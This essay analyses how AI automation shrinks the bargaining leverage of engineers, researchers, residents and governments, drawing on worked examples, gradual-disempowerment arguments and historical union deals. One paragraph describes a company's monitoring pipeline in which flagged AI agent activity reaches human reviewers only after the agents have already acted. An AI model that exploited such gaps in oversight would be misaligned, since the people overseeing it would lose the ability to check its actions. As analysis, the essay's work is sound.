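Suppose a company has ten engineers who each work 40 hours a week. A software change takes nine hours to write and one to review, so together they finish 40 changes a week, each worth $5,000. Then AI takes over the writing, which is 90% of the labor, and does it almost instantly. The engineers now spend all their time reviewing and finish 400 changes a week. Later, the company gets an AI reviewer and keeps it on standby. It could review every change, but the errors it misses would cost an average of $250 per change.

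| | Changes finished per week | Weekly loss if all ten engineers stop |
|---|---|---|
| People write and review | 40 | $200,000 |
| AI writes, people review | 400 | $2,000,000 |
| AI writes, people review, AI reviewer on standby | 400 | $100,000 |

The engineers' leverage grows tenfold when AI takes over 90% of their work, then falls to half its original level once the company has a substitute for the last 10%. Their job is the same before and after the company gets that substitute, so they might not notice how much leverage they have lost.

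Anthropic already has an imperfect substitute for human code reviewers. It calculated that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. If human reviewers stopped work, the company could therefore keep making at least non-critical changes, though with more risk.

The tenfold gain also depends on the company having 400 worthwhile changes to make. If it needed only 40, one reviewer could handle them all, and the company could lay off the other nine. The remaining reviewer would have more workplace bargaining power, because they could hold up the whole project, but less marketplace bargaining power, because nine unemployed engineers would know how to do the job.

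Real work seldom has a single strict bottleneck. In a discussion of an estimate by Kwa, a METR researcher, one participant points out that if engineers had spent half their time on other tasks that couldn't be sped up, faster coding could at most double the amount of useful code. By the same reasoning, an eightfold increase would require those tasks to have taken at most an eighth of their time. Either AI has sped up the other tasks too, or much of the extra code is worth less.

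Workers also gain no leverage from a task if the rest of the work can continue without it. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of AI agents' activity for closer inspection each week, and that about 50 of those go to human reviewers. The agents have already acted by then, so if the reviewers walked out, the company would lose a safety check, but the agents could keep working unless a rule required them to stop.

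### Could companies and states stop needing people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the problem from single workplaces to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, buy, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, companies and states that keep relying on people may fall behind those that don't. Human influence could then shrink without a coup or any AI system seizing power. Losses in one area would also make it harder to resist losses in another. For example, people who earn less have less to spend on political campaigns.

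In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine compare advanced AI to oil. A government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them than one that taxes their wages. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies a similar source of income that doesn't depend on people. They predict that companies will first stop hiring junior staff and then automate more senior jobs. They want developers to build tools that make people more productive, and governments to spread control of AI more widely.

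Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that gradual disempowerment was plausible if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user intended. People could then ask their systems for warnings and help in keeping control. But advice is of limited use to someone who has nothing left to bargain with, so this objection works best for people who still own property or hold office.

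In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades and many jobs to shift toward supervising it. If they are right, people would still be able to hold up work by withholding approval, as reviewers can, and societies would have more time to adapt. People would keep this leverage only if companies were unable to automate supervision or weren't allowed to.

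The comparison with oil is also open to dispute. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals generally didn't make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and stayed one, which suggests that institutions built earlier can survive oil wealth. Pensioners in many countries also have a lot of political influence without working. But they share the vote with people whose labor and taxes the state still needs, so their example doesn't show what would happen if the state needed nobody's labor or taxes.

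Piven starts from the same dependence on people but expects specialization to increase it. The disagreement is about whether the specialists have to be people, because workers in a factory that has moved abroad can strike, while software that fills the new positions can't.

Automation may still create new dependence on people for some time. A developer that replaced its researchers with AI would need more chips and electricity, and so more cooperation from the people who provide them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back progress even once AI does the research. In that case, chip technicians, electricians and utilities would gain leverage as researchers lost it. Piven's argument would fail only when machines could do those jobs too, or when the people who did them could no longer organize.

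### Whose leverage would decline first

Leverage from labor is more exposed to automation than leverage from law, land or votes. This ranking is rough and based on what AI can do now.

| Group | Main source of leverage | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Data annotators | Labor | AI that rates answers, which developers already use |
| Software engineers and junior researchers | Labor | Coding agents, which developers already use |
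| Chip designers | Labor | Agents that can design a leading chip |
| Leading researchers | Labor and reputation | AI that can choose good research directions |
| Chip-plant technicians and electricians | Labor | Robots that can repair machines and wire buildings |
| Customers | Spending | Lower wages, or reliance on a single AI supplier |
| Residents | Votes, land and local law | State or federal laws that override local control |
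| National governments | Law | Dependence on AI for revenue and essential services |

The order could change. Leading researchers might lose their leverage before chip designers do, for example, because developers are working hardest on automating their own research. Technicians and electricians seem safer for now, but their leverage also depends on continued demand for chips and data centers.

Residents keep their votes even when AI systems can do engineers' work. Cheap software might even strengthen residents, because land and electricity would make up more of what a developer still needed. The danger for residents is that they come to depend on the developer's money. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, gets more than a third of its general revenue from them. Even so, in 2025 its elected supervisors ended the rule that had allowed data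 centers in some areas without a public hearing. A county that relies on data centers for revenue can therefore still restrict new ones, though closing existing ones would be much harder.

### Has AI workers' power nearly peaked?

Lovely argues that AI researchers are working to make themselves obsolete, and that if they succeed, they will lose their leverage first and everyone else will lose theirs later. They are currently irreplaceable and expensive, so employers have a strong incentive to replace them with chips. He therefore urges them to use their leverage while they have it. Some people were predicting full automation of AI research in 2026, but Lovely expected it to take longer.

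His argument is persuasive about the long run, but less so about the timing. If each researcher now directs far more work, losing one harms the company more, so leading researchers' leverage may still be growing. Ordinary software workers' leverage may already have peaked. Thaa writes that AI threatens their bargaining power, but her interviews predate ChatGPT, so they can't measure the change.

Nobody can reliably identify the peak in advance, and the fall could be sudden. In the code-review example, the engineers lost 95% of their leverage on the day the standby became good enough. Researchers might win somewhat less by acting a year too early, but waiting a year too long might leave them with nothing. Because organizing can also take years, there is a case for starting early even for people who doubt the most aggressive forecasts.

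Researchers could try to preserve their leverage by refusing to help automate their own jobs. But each of them gains from using AI to work faster, and the company needs only some of them to cooperate. Refusal also becomes less effective as AI does more of the automation work itself.

### Turning temporary leverage into lasting rights

American West Coast dockworkers faced a similar choice in 1960, when shipping companies wanted to introduce containers and other labor-saving methods. Their union accepted the new methods in exchange for protection from layoffs, early retirement and a fund worth about $5 million a year. Afterward, the ports needed far fewer workers per ton of cargo, but union members still operated the cranes. More than 40 years later, they could still disrupt trade enough for President Bush to invoke the Taft-Hartley Act.

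New York's newspaper printers got a worse result from a similar bargain. In 1974 their union let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* introduce computerized typesetting in return for lifetime jobs for about 1,800 printers. The printers kept their wages, but the contract gave them no control over any step that the new process needed. Reporters and editors could now enter text directly into the system, so a printers' strike no longer threatened the newspapers.

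AI researchers may end up more like the printers, since nothing guarantees that they will keep even one essential step of the work. The individual right of refusal that DeepMind's organizers want would have little effect if Google no longer needed employees for the project. The limits on military use and the independent oversight body they also want could remain effective for longer, because these could bind the company whether people or machines did the work.

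Such limits also need someone who can enforce them after the researchers have gone. If only a union can sue the company, the agreement may become unenforceable once the union has no members at the company. A law that a regulator enforces doesn't have this weakness, although a later legislature can repeal it.

IPPR proposes benefits that workers with little leverage at any one company could keep when they change jobs. A levy would finance a fund for each worker to spend on training, legal help or membership of a union or another accredited organization. Workers could then pay for representation even after losing their jobs to automation, but only if they had won the levy while governments still needed their support.
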